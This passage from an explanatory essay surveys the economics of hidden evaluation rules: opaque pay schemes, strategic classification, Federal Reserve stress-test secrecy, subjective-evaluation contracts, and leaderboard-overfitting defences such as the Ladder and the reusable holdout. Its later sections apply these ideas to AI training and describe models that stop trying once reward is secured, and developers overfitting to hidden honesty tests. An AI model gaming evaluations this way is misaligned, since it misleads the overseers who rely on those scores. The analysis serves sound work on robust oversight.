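The two models give different results because the agent can reduce its risk in only one of them. The hospital can do so by balancing its effort between the tasks, which is what the ministry wants. If its risk aversion doubles, the gap between the tasks shrinks from 10 hours to 5, and the compensation for risk falls from 51 to about 26. (Greater risk aversion also makes measurement errors more costly, but it does so under published weights too.) An employee has only one kind of effort to choose, and no amount of it brings the bonuses of 1/4 and 2 closer together, so risk aversion only adds to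 the firm's costs.

The firm also hides the rule for a different reason than the ministry, which withholds information that the hospital would use to neglect a task. The firm profits because employees in the expensive division expect more than they will get, and the scheme fails if they work out why. An overseer might defend such a scheme as protection against gaming when it mainly saves money. But opacity doesn't always hurt the people subject to it. When Haupt and Hitzig apply their model to ride-hailing, opaque pay leaves drivers better off on average, though some can lose.

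### When agents guess the rule

The hospital and the employees know the possible payments and the odds, but a loan applicant usually knows neither the formula nor the alternatives and has to guess from what happened to other people. Credit-scoring companies keep their formulas secret, yet advice on how to raise a score is easy to find online. In Germany, volunteers collected people's data to reconstruct the formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company.

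*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies how such guesses affect the accuracy of the lender's decisions. The lender uses a classifier, a rule that sorts applicants into "approve" and "deny", and has chosen one that allows for applicants improving their figures when this is easy enough. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their guess about the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the real one. If the price is positive, the lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

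When a lender hides its scoring rule, a small error in applicants' guess about the rule can lead the lender to make many more mistakes. Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with 50 or more would repay a loan. Anyone can inflate their score by up to 10 points, and will do so if they expect it to get them a loan, so the lender sets the pass mark at 60. If it publishes the mark, everyone with a true score from 50 to 60 inflates it to 60 and passes. Nobody below 50 can reach the mark, so the lender makes no mistakes.

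Suppose the lender hides the mark and applicants believe it is 59. Those with true scores between 50 and 59 inflate them to exactly 59 and fail. Those between 59 and 60 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and fail too. The guess is wrong about only 1% of scores, but the lender turns away 10% of applicants by mistake. Ghalme and colleagues call this group the enlargement set. It is much larger than the 1% because people who game a rule go only as far as they think they need to. An overestimate would do less damage here. If applicants believed the mark was 61, only those between 50 and 51 would give up and fail.

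The price of opacity can also be negative. Suppose the lender had set the mark at 50 without allowing for gaming. If it published the mark, applicants with true scores between 40 and 50 would inflate them and get loans they could not repay. If it hid the mark and those applicants guessed it was 49, they would all fail, and the lender would be right about everyone. Secrecy would then correct the lender's error, but only because applicants happened to guess too low.

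Whether secrecy helps depends partly on how accurate a published rule would be, because secrecy can correct only the mistakes the lender would make with that rule. Suppose the lender would misjudge 3% of applicants with a published rule, and applicants' ignorance of the rule changes the verdict for 10%. At most 3 of those 10 percentage points can be corrections, so at least 7 are new mistakes. In general, secrecy raises the error rate if it changes more than twice as many verdicts as the lender would get wrong with a published rule.

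Hiding the rule makes applicants' behaviour harder for the lender to predict, so, as Ghalme and colleagues put it, the firm keeps itself in the dark. If the lender knew what applicants believed, it could avoid the problem by adjusting its rule to their guess. Regular updates make the problem worse. If last year's mark was 59 and applicants learned it from last year's results, secretly raising it to 60 is enough to produce the 10% error.

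Ghalme and colleagues also ran experiments on synthetic data and on a large set of loan requests, and found that the price of opacity can be quite large. On the loan data, secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections, who have fewer results to learn from. Still, the lender in this work assumes applicants know its rule even though it has hidden it. A lender that allowed for applicants guessing the rule wrong might do better.

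### Bank stress tests

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 scenario, announced in February, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Fed applies its own models to each bank's assets to estimate how far the bank's capital, its cushion against losses, would fall. The larger the estimated fall, the more capital the bank has to hold. Banks have long known the scenario before the test, but not the full models. Until 2019 the Fed described the models only in broad terms. After that it released some equations and illustrated the results on hypothetical loan portfolios.

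Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the Fed, defended the secrecy in 2016, warning that without it banks would load up on risks that the models captured badly. Banks complained that even if they prepared as well as they could, they might still fail the test unexpectedly and at a high cost. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, take both arguments seriously. In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one, and knows better than the regulator how the risky asset would do in a crisis. The regulator has only a noisy estimate, and the bank passes with the risky asset only if the estimate is above a pass mark. A bank that fails has to give up the asset and suffers a further cost. Because the bank does not bear all the damage a crisis would do to others, it would like to take the risk even when doing so is bad for society.

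Suppose a bank is considering a loan that would earn it 7 if the loan passes the regulator's test and cost it 10 if the loan fails. Good loans, which society wants, pass 70% of the time, and bad loans pass 40% of the time. If the regulator reveals its estimate in advance, the bank makes every loan that will pass, including four in ten of the bad ones. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to rely on what it knows about the loan. A good loan earns it 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.9 on average, and a bad one 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 10 = −3.2. The bank therefore proposes only good loans, acting on private knowledge that the regulator could not have obtained by asking.

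With a harder test, secrecy makes the bank too cautious. If good loans pass only half the time, they bring the bank −1.5 on average, and it stops making them. Leitner and Williams cite research suggesting that this can happen in practice, since uncertainty about a new mortgage regulation led banks to lend less. In their model, the regulator can solve the problem with an easier test. They prove that complete secrecy always beats complete disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely.

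If a bank is more willing to take risks, secrecy requires a harder test. Suppose a loan that passes is worth 20 to the bank. It will then make bad loans whenever they have more than a one in three chance of passing. To deter it, the regulator might have to set a pass mark that only 30% of bad loans and 50% of good ones meet. The regulator may do better to disclose a little, such as whether the estimate is above or below a certain level. A low result deters the bank without such a hard test, though a high one encourages some bad loans. In the published version of the paper, Leitner and Williams (2023) add that some disclosure may also be best if capital shortfalls are not very costly.

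Both solutions assume the regulator can fit the test to each bank. If every bank faces the same pass mark, a test that deters the bank with 20 to gain would stop the bank with 7 to gain from making good loans. Leitner and Williams show that full transparency is better than secrecy if banks differ enough.

### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

The Fed announced in December 2024 that it would make its stress test more transparent, and banking groups sued it the same month to get more access and a say in the rules. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), describes the Fed's October 2025 proposal to publish every model in full, including its equations, variables and coefficients and the reasons for choosing them. The Fed would also ask for public comment each year on the scenarios, and on any change that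 could move a single bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points or the average by 0.1.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the proposal mainly on grounds of fairness. She complained that the programme had "limited transparency", large swings from year to year and no meaningful way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Aiken and colleagues add that outsiders can find mistakes in published models, and that banks can plan better if they know how a new line of business will affect their capital requirement. Leitner and Williams leave the benefit of finding mistakes out of their model, since the quality of their regulator's estimate doesn't depend on disclosure.

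Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against. In Barr (2025), *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and would temporarily buy protection they could not maintain in a real crisis. If many banks crowded into the same favourably treated assets, the test could create a new danger to the system. Banks might also stop investing in their own methods of measuring risk and rely on the Fed's, a situation he called a "model monoculture". Aiken and colleagues list the same danger among the drawbacks. Leitner and Williams had warned that even illustrating the models on hypothetical portfolios could make banks' holdings more alike.

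Barr also expected public comment to weaken the test gradually, because banks would object only to whatever raised their requirements. He calculated that the proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The staff expected changes to the revenue models to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the new revenue models relied partly on the industry's own estimates of income and expenses, which gave banks a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

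Some features of the new system limit gaming. The proposal moved the date of the tested balance sheets from the end of December to the end of September, about two weeks before the Fed publishes its draft scenarios. The change was meant to leave time for comments, but it also means that a bank can't rearrange the tested balance sheet after seeing the scenarios. The bank will still know the formulas, and Barr argued that new limits on scenario design would make the scenarios easier to predict too.

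In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first correct its stress test models in response to public comments. Barr dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026). He had warned that public comment would make the tests stagnate, and he saw the freeze, which left requirements based on outdated information, as an example. The Federal Reserve (2026) then ran that year's test on largely unchanged models.

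*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. A Chinese news report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, gives more detail. The rules closely follow the proposals. From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's last two results, and it expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks each year, and only the worse result will count, so a bank that protects itself against one shock can still do badly on the other. The Fed also asked for comments on a better way to model the kind of income Barr had worried about.

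The Fed has moved away from the secrecy that Leitner and Williams favour in their simplest case. This may still be the right choice, because the Fed tests 32 very different banks, from credit card companies to Wall Street trading firms, and in their model transparency can be better when the same pass mark has to apply to every bank. It is still unclear how much banks will game the published models. According to Barr, the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. The Fed has also not yet set any capital requirements with models revised after public comment. If the gaming turns out to be serious, the Fed cannot make the published models secret again and can only replace them, and under the new rules it has to publish any material change for comment before using it.

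## Verdicts the agent cannot check

Many overseers gain from a bad verdict, unlike the Federal Reserve, which saves no money by failing a bank. An employer that has promised a bonus for good work can keep the money by calling the work bad. A buyer who pays by quality can claim that the goods arrived damaged. Such a lie is risky if the agent or a court can see the evidence, but if only the overseer can see it, the agent has to assume that the overseer will lie whenever it gains from lying. An agent that expects a bad verdict whatever it does has no reason to behave well, so an overseer that judges on private evidence has to make its own honesty credible too.

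Economists have mostly studied this problem by asking how an employer can get people to work hard. "Effort" in their models can stand for anything the overseer wants that is burdensome to the agent, including a truthful report that loses the agent money.

### Why credible verdicts destroy value

The overseer will always announce whichever verdict costs it less, so it has a reason to lie unless both cost it the same. But the agent must end up worse off after a bad verdict, or it would gain nothing from effort. The agent must therefore lose something that the overseer does not gain. MacLeod (2003) worked out the best contract under this constraint for a single evaluation in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*. Georgiadis gives a short proof in the lecture notes *Principal-Agent Problem with Subjective Evaluations*. Economists call the loss "burning money", although the money may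 go to a third party. Fuchs (2005), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, mentions baseball clubs that fine their players and give the fines to charity.

Suppose a good outcome is 90% likely if the agent makes an effort and 50% likely if it does not, and effort costs the agent 2. Effort then lowers the chance of a bad outcome by 40 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the agent loses at least 5 after a bad outcome (0.4 × 5 = 2). An agent that always makes the effort still has a bad outcome 10% of the time, so the contract wastes 0.5 on average, even though nobody shirks or lies. If a court could check the evidence, the overseer could keep the 5 as a fine and nothing would be wasted.

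In general, if the chance of a good outcome is p with effort and q without, and effort costs c, the expected waste is

c(1 − p) / (p − q)

The waste is zero if effort guarantees a good outcome, because the penalty then deters low effort without ever being imposed. With more than two grades, the cheapest contract burns money only after the worst grade, which is the strongest sign of low effort. It pays the same for all other grades, so pay varies less than performance.

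### Reviewing several periods together

An overseer that evaluates the agent repeatedly can reduce the waste by combining the evaluations. Fuchs shows that, over a fixed number of periods, the best contract burns money only if every outcome was bad. If neither side discounts the future, the penalty for n periods is

Z = c / [(p − q)(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

With the same numbers as before, this gives:

| Periods reviewed together | Penalty if all outcomes are bad | Chance of the penalty with effort | Expected waste | Expected waste with separate reviews |
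|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A three-period review wastes no more than a one-period review while motivating three times as much effort, because the penalty grows exactly as fast as its probability shrinks. An agent that shirks in one of the three periods saves 2, but it raises its chance of three bad outcomes from 0.1% to 0.5% and its expected loss from 0.5 to 2.5, so it gains nothing. Shirking twice would save 4 but raise the expected loss to 12.5. A penalty just large enough to deter the first lapse therefore more than deters further lapses.

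Pooling works only if the agent does not learn its results until the end. If the agent hears that its first outcome was good, it knows it can no longer have three bad ones and stops making an effort. Fuchs proves that without discounting, any informative message before the end makes this contract unworkable.

A penalty of 500 for saving 2 is also more than most agents could pay or most courts would enforce, and one honest agent in a thousand would suffer it. The calculation is sensitive to errors in the overseer's estimates. If effort led to a good outcome 80% of the time, rather than the 90% the overseer believed, an honest agent would be eight times as likely to be penalized, and its expected loss would rise from 0.5 to 4.

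### Dismissal

Employers rarely burn money, but they can dismiss the agent instead, which destroys whatever the two sides would have gained by continuing. In the contracts Fuchs studies, the agent's wage equals the average value of its work, so the overseer expects no future profit and loses nothing by dismissing the agent. The agent loses a valuable position. The penalty cannot exceed the value of that position, and this limits how long a review can last.

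Suppose each period of effort creates a net value of 3, and both sides value the next period 1% less than the current one. A job that lasted forever would be worth 300. With a review every period, the overseer has to dismiss the agent with a probability of about 2% after a bad outcome, which reduces the job's value to 250. With a review every two periods, it dismisses the agent with a probability of about 19% after two bad outcomes, and the job is worth about 275. A three-period review would need a loss of 500, more than the job is worth. If both sides are more patient, they can go longer between reviews and lose a smaller share of the value. Fuchs also finds that an overseer can usually do better still by remembering old results instead of discarding them after each review.

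*Subjective Evaluation versus Public Information* (Bester and Münster, 2013) gives another reason to prefer dismissal. Burning 5 costs the overseer 5 whatever the agent did, whereas dismissing a good performer usually costs more than dismissing a bad one. Suppose a project will be worth 20 if the agent has done well and 4 if it has not. The overseer pays a bonus of 5 after a good verdict, but after a bad one it pays no bonus and has to stop the project halfway, losing half its value. A bad verdict therefore saves the overseer 5 but costs it 10 if the verdict is false and only 2 if it is true, so the overseer tells the truth in both cases. If the agent does well 90% of the time, the average waste is 0.2, compared with 0.5 for burning money. Dismissal alone is too weak early in a project, when there is little finished work to lose. If stopping the project lost only a tenth of its value, a false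 bad verdict would cost 2, and the overseer would have to burn at least 3 as well.

MacLeod's best contract uses bonuses, and he concludes that the right to dismiss is not necessary for good incentives. But his overseer can burn money. Where that is impractical, dismissal is the more realistic penalty.

### Keeping the penalty credible

Once the overseer has announced a bad verdict, both sides would rather share the 5 than burn it. Lang (2023), in *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations*, points out that if they can renegotiate, the overseer again profits from bad verdicts. He suggests replacing the burned money with a gamble. For example, the employer pays 100 after a good verdict, and after a bad one it tosses a coin and pays either 40 or 160. Both cost the employer 100 on average, but a risk-averse employee prefers the certain 100. After the coin toss, the side that gained from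 it will refuse to renegotiate.

Another weakness is that if an overseer loses equally from both verdicts, it is indifferent between them, so anything else that affects its choice can outweigh the evidence. In *Robust relational contracts with subjective performance evaluation* (Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman, 2022), the overseer's revenues vary slightly for reasons that only it observes. It gives a good verdict when it expects high revenues, to preserve the relationship, and a bad verdict when it expects low ones, so the agent's effort no longer affects the verdict. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that if the agent's effort is predictable, it must be zero, however small these variations are. Their result covers both MacLeod's contract and Fuchs's. The half-finished project example is less vulnerable because the overseer there strictly prefers to give a truthful verdict.

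With two agents, the overseer can promise a prize to the better performer and toss a coin if they tie. It has to pay the prize to one of them, so it cannot save money by lying, and no value is destroyed. If both agents make an effort, each wins half the time. An agent that shirks against a hard-working rival wins 30% of the time. Effort therefore raises an agent's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, so a prize of 10 is enough to offset an effort cost of 2. The overseer can lower base pay to fund the prize.

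Fuchs warns that the two agents may collude, sabotage each other or court the overseer's favour, and that the overseer may collude with one of them. An overseer that does not care who wins can also give in to slight favouritism. A tournament also creates a problem for honesty in particular. It rewards an agent for being more honest than its rival, so two agents that always lie would share the prizes equally.

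He also suggests handing the evaluation to a supervisor on a fixed wage, who gains nothing from a bad verdict. But the supervisor must be paid and could be bribed. Sometimes another third party can check the verdict itself, or a cryptographic proof can verify it.

### How much to tell the agent, and when

Fuchs proves that for any contract in his model, another gives both sides the same value with a constant wage, no bonuses, and no feedback until dismissal. The agent can still infer from keeping its job that its record is not disastrous. Feedback is therefore unnecessary for motivation in this model, where the agent already knows how to do the job.

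A two-period example shows why silence can be cheaper for the overseer. In *The Incentive Effects of Interim Performance Evaluations* (Lizzeri, Meyer and Persico, 1999), the agent chooses its chance of success in each period, and only the overseer sees the results. Suppose a chance of e costs the agent 80e³/3, so a 50% chance costs about 3.3. If the overseer says nothing after the first period and pays 40 for two successes, the agent chooses a 50% chance in each period and receives 10 on average.

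An agent that learned of a first failure under this contract would give up, because it could no longer earn the 40. To get the same total effort with feedback, the overseer must also reward a success that follows a failure. The cheapest contract pays about 42 for two successes and about 10 for a success in the second period alone. The agent then aims for a 72% chance of a second-period success after a success and a 34% chance after a failure. Its average pay rises to about 16, because uneven effort costs more than steady effort and the agent can take advantage of what it has learned.

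Lizzeri and colleagues also consider a manager who cannot change the rewards. If the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, feedback usually increases both total effort and the wage bill. A manager judged on output but not wages would therefore give feedback even if the firm would do better without it.

An overseer can also start silent and become open later. *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2024) studies an agent that can succeed only once, at a random moment while it is working. The success is evidence of work but has no value in itself, and only the overseer sees it. The agent stops working if the overseer reports the success at once. If the overseer stays silent, the agent keeps working but demands a larger reward, because some of its work may come after the success and earn nothing.

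For example, let a week's work be worth 1 to the overseer and cost the agent 0.2, and let success arrive at a rate of 0.1 per week of work. If there is no pressing deadline, the formulas of Ely and colleagues give these averages:

| Feedback | Weeks of work | Reward paid | Left for the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reported at once | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Complete silence for 16 weeks | 16.1 | 8 | 8.1 |
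| Silence for 14 weeks, then success reported at once | 16.4 | 6.5 | 9.9 |

The two-phase policy is the best possible. The overseer pays 8 for a success in the silent phase and 2 for a later one. Motivating the agent costs the overseer 0.20 per week of work with immediate feedback and 0.50 with complete silence. The silence has to come first because later silence would require large late rewards, and the agent would put off working until those were available unless the overseer raised the earlier rewards too. If a week's work costs the agent at least half of what it is worth, the overseer never gains from silence.

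Ely and colleagues see a parallel in professional firms, where partners sometimes keep junior staff uninformed to prolong their trial period. The management writer who described the practice advised against it because it can discourage strong performers. Keeping people uninformed may also be the wrong choice when they compete with each other. In *Optimal Feedback in Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues find that the best contest keeps contestants fully informed of their own successes and tells them at fixed intervals whether anyone has succeeded. If so, the successful contestants share the prize equally.

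### Vague grades

Feedback can also tell the agent about its ability. *Vague by Design* (Ostrizek, 2019) argues that an overseer may want to hide that information even if it could prove every result. Suppose all agents succeed 30% of the time without effort. Effort costs the agent 2 and raises the success rate to 50% for those with low ability and 90% for those with high ability. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to have low or high ability expects effort to add 40 percentage points, so a bonus of 5 for success motivates it, and the overseer pays 3.5 on average. If agents knew their ability, those with low ability would need a bonus of 10 and those with high ability a bonus of 3.33, and the overseer would pay 4 on average.

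Ostrizek finds that the best early grades are imprecise and tough. Bad work always gets a low grade, but good work sometimes does too, so a low grade doesn't convince an agent that it lacks ability. He assumes the overseer has to pay for each period's work in that period. If it could postpone all payment and information to the end, it would do better to grade precisely then. The advice changes for agents that underestimate themselves, since accurate grades can correct that costly mistake.

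Lizzeri and colleagues instead recommend telling agents about their ability but not their results. In their model, ability affects only how much the overseer values the agent's effort. An agent that learns its work is worthless can stop, which saves money. Ostrizek's overseer wants effort from every agent, so it gains nothing when an agent with low ability becomes discouraged.

These models mostly leave out the main everyday reason for feedback, which is to help people do better. Lizzeri and colleagues acknowledge this benefit but set it aside to study motivation alone. If an agent knows only that its ten-part report failed, it may have to recheck all ten parts, or may change a part that was right. An overseer that stays silent therefore slows the agent's improvement, in addition to having to offer larger rewards. Silence makes most sense when the agent already knows what honest conduct requires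 and needs only a reason to follow it.

### Justifications and self-evaluations

An overseer that can, with effort, reveal some of its evidence does not have to explain every verdict. In *Communicating Subjective Evaluations* (Lang, 2014), the overseer can spend time justifying a verdict, which prevents it from passing off good work as bad. Under the best contract, it justifies only unfavorable verdicts, because favorable ones cost the overseer more and so give the agent no reason for suspicion.

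Suppose the overseer has to pay out 100 unless the agent confirms that it received a justification, and a justification costs the overseer 6. The overseer will justify a verdict only if doing so lowers the payment by at least 6. It therefore gives no wages between 94 and 100, and everyone whose work is good enough gets 100. The agent's confirmation does not affect its own wage, so it gains nothing by denying that it heard the reasons. (Any difference would go to a third party.)

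Lang offers this as an explanation for the generous ratings common in firms. In one study he cites, 60% to 70% of employees were rated in the top two categories. Firms often blame soft-hearted supervisors, but he points out that the generosity tends to disappear when ratings guide training but not pay. His theory fits this pattern, though kindness could still be part of the cause. If the evidence has to stay completely secret, the overseer cannot justify its verdict and must again destroy value after the worst one.

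The agent's view can also keep the overseer honest, and it matters who reports first. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation: The Effects of Timing, Malfeasance and Guile* (MacLeod and Tan, 2016) finds that when the overseer reports first, the agent's pay depends only on the overseer's verdict, and the overseer is punished if the agent disagrees. This works best if the agent can judge its own performance by the overseer's standards. Lang's later paper finds that an overseer benefits from teaching the agent those standards. Hiding the scoring rule therefore also makes the agent less able to recognise a false verdict.

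When the agent reports first, its claim affects its own pay, and the overseer punishes claims that do not fit the evidence. MacLeod and Tan warn that the agent may then plan both to shirk and to lie about it. Suppose an agent receives 10 for claiming good work and 7 for admitting poor work, and effort again costs it 2. An agent that claimed good work loses 1 if the overseer's evidence points to poor work, which happens 10% of the time with effort and 50% of the time without.

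| What the agent does | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Works and claims good work | 7.9 |
| Works and reports poor work | 5 |
| Shirks and admits it | 7 |
| Shirks and claims good work | 9.5 |

An agent gains the most by both shirking and lying, even though it has no reason to lie if it has worked and no reason to shirk if it intends to be honest. The overseer must raise the penalty to 5 to prevent this. MacLeod and Tan cite Volkswagen as a real case, since it cheated the emissions test and advertised its cars as green.

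Bhaskar and colleagues have the agent and the overseer report at the same time. The agent says whether it made an effort, the overseer says whether the outcome was good, and a mismatch makes the relationship more likely to end. For the overseer's evidence to help it predict the agent's report, the agent has to shirk occasionally and admit it. If it shirks 10% of the time, the overseer should expect an admission 36% of the time after a bad outcome, but only 6% of the time after a good one. With suitably weighted penalties for each kind of mismatch, both sides then strictly prefer to tell the truth, so small changes in the overseer's revenues no longer affect whether they report honestly. The necessary shirking and the extra penalties can be very small. In practice, though, an overseer may find it hard to accept a system that requires the agent to shirk sometimes.

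### What carries over to AI training

MacLeod and Fuchs studied overseers who can save money by inventing a bad verdict. A developer that trains a model by reward saves nothing this way, because the reward is a number and a high one costs no more than a low one. A false score would also train the model in the wrong direction. The developer can still score answers wrongly by mistake, but destroying value would not reduce such mistakes.

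Pooled reviews also transfer poorly from employees to models. An employee can read the contract and fear a penalty that almost never occurs, while ordinary reinforcement learning changes a model through the scores it actually receives. With the earlier numbers, a model that never made an effort would receive the penalty for three bad outcomes in one review out of eight. Once it made an effort nearly every time, it would receive the penalty about once in a thousand reviews and learn little from the rest. The single score would also not show which of the three answers to change. If scores were withheld for a while, as in the silent phase, the model would get no training during that time.

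The work on interim evaluations may be more relevant within a single long task. A model that sees intermediate results could learn to stop trying once they show that it has secured the reward or can no longer earn it. A developer could hide those results, but then the model could not use them to correct its work.

The overseer is again tempted to misreport when money depends on its verdict about an AI system. A developer that pays outsiders for each flaw they find in its model can avoid paying by declaring, on secret evidence, that a flaw isn't real. It would face the same temptation if it promised a model an expensive reward for admitting misconduct. When it judges whether its own model is safe to sell, however, it gains from a favorable verdict, so a credible arrangement has to penalize the developer for a false pass.

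## What repeated results reveal about a hidden test

Even if an overseer hides every item of a test and reports only a score, the test loses some of its value with each report. The agent learns from the scores which of its attempts happened to suit this particular test, and it can keep those and drop the rest.

### The best of 500 guessers

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and 500 people answer every item by tossing a coin. Each can expect 500 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 16 items, or 1.6 percentage points. The highest of 500 such scores is on average about three standard deviations above the mean, so the winner gets about 55%. On new items, the winner could expect only 50%. A similar error arises when a developer tries 500 versions of a model on a hidden lie test and keeps the one with the highest honesty rate. The versions may differ in honesty, so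 the choice is not pure luck, but the winning score will still tend to overstate that version's honesty.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes, and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high.

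An agent that sets out to game the test can gain far more by combining its guesses. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions like those on Kaggle, where participants submit a list of answers and receive a score. The attacker submits random lists, keeps those that score above 50%, and then answers each item the way most of the kept lists do. Each kept list is only slightly more accurate than chance (about 51.3% in the example), but the majority vote adds up these small advantages.

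| Random lists submitted | Score of the best list | Score of the majority vote | Score of either on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 500 | 55% | 65% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 56% | 90% | 50% |

With k submissions and n items, the gain from picking the best list grows roughly as √(log k / n), and the gain from combining lists grows as √(k/n) until it nears the maximum.

### Fewer submissions and rounded scores

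The simplest remedy is to limit submissions, as Kaggle does. With ten submissions, either method gains only about two points. But a limit also slows honest participants, and a dishonest one can open a second account.

Slightly rounding the scores does not stop the combining attack. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is about three percentage points on a test of 1,000 items. Kaggle rounded to the fifth decimal place, which is much too fine to prevent it.

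Kaggle also splits its hidden test in two. Participants see their scores on one part during the competition, and the other part decides the final ranking. This protects the final ranking only as long as the overseer reports nothing from the second part, and the running scores can still be inflated. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC reasoning test had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and acknowledged the risk that developers had overfitted to those tasks.

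### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own remedy is to report a new score only when it clearly beats the agent's previous best. The overseer chooses a step, say one point, and scores each submission in private. If the score beats the best reported so far by more than the step, the overseer reports it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the overseer repeats the old best. If the old best is 80%, a submission that scores 81.4% gets "81%", while submissions that score 80.6% and 60% both get "80%".

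With a step of one point, a new score can appear only about 100 times, however many submissions the agent makes. Everything the agent learns about the hidden items comes from when those new scores appeared and what they were. There are few enough such histories that a large test is probably accurate for every submission that any of them could lead to. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a well-chosen step, the reported best score is very likely to be within about

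(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the true accuracy of the best submission so far, up to a constant factor. Raising the number of submissions on a 1,000-item test from 500 to 500,000 increases this bound by only about 15%, whereas √(k/n) would grow 32-fold. The price is a larger test. Halving the error takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times for submissions fixed in advance.

Choosing the step is difficult, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new submission with the previous best item by item, and reports the new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. They have no proof for this version, but it resisted their attack on a simulated test with 4,000 hidden answers. New records soon become rare when submissions are random. If 500 people take the test in turn and answer by tossing coins, only about seven will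 beat everyone before them, so the attacker has few lists of answers worth combining.

Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. The competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary competition, but not that it prevents overfitting.

The guarantee applies to each account separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which makes extra accounts useless.

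The Ladder also withholds information that an honest agent could use. A developer whose model has become slightly more honest gets the same answer as one whose model has become much worse.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a method that can answer questions about any submission, not just the best. It requires two sets of examples from the same source. The agent has full access to the training set, and the overseer keeps the other, the holdout, hidden. For each submission, the overseer follows these steps:

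1. It compares the submission's score on the training set with its score on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, it reports the training score, which the agent could have calculated itself. The agent learns only that the scores are close.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout score with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
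4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The overseer also adds noise to the threshold so that the agent can't locate it exactly. An agent whose models score 80% in training and 79% on the holdout can continue almost indefinitely, while one whose models keep scoring 80% in training and 70% on the holdout soon uses up the budget. The number of questions the overseer can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of the answers reveal overfitting.

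The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about people so that changing one person's record barely changes the chance of any given result. Here it protects test items. If no single item has much influence on the answers, the agent cannot fit its model to individual items.

Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst selected the 500 attributes that best matched the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. On an ordinary holdout, the classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate, although no classifier could do better than 50%. With the reusable holdout, the analyst was not misled. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found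 a good classifier.

The proof requires far more data than the experiment used. Its formula calls for more than five million holdout examples to keep 100 answers within five points of the truth with 95% confidence, even with the smallest budget. Dwork and colleagues say these values are not meant for direct use. The public and private parts of the MASK lie test could in principle serve as the two sets, but the private part has only 500 examples, so an overseer would be relying on the method's success in experiments rather than on the proof.

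### One-bit feedback for AI research agents

An overseer can reveal even less by reporting only whether a submission beat the previous best. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave this one-bit feedback to AI agents that design and train other models. On eight datasets, from census records to language modelling, the agents did at least as well as they did with full numerical scores.

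One-bit feedback also makes leakage easy to count. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories that end in a seventh improvement. The error limit depends only on the logarithm of this number, so it grows slowly. With 5,000 hidden examples, the true accuracy of the first submission lies within 2.4 points of its hidden score, and that of the seventh improvement lies within 4.7 points. These limits hold for all the improvements together with 95% confidence. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies similar counting to AI agents that repeatedly revise themselves and learn only whether the overseer accepted each revision.

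The agents in this experiment had plenty of training data to check their own work against, so they hardly needed the overseer's scores. A developer that can't measure honesty well by itself would probably need detailed scores more.

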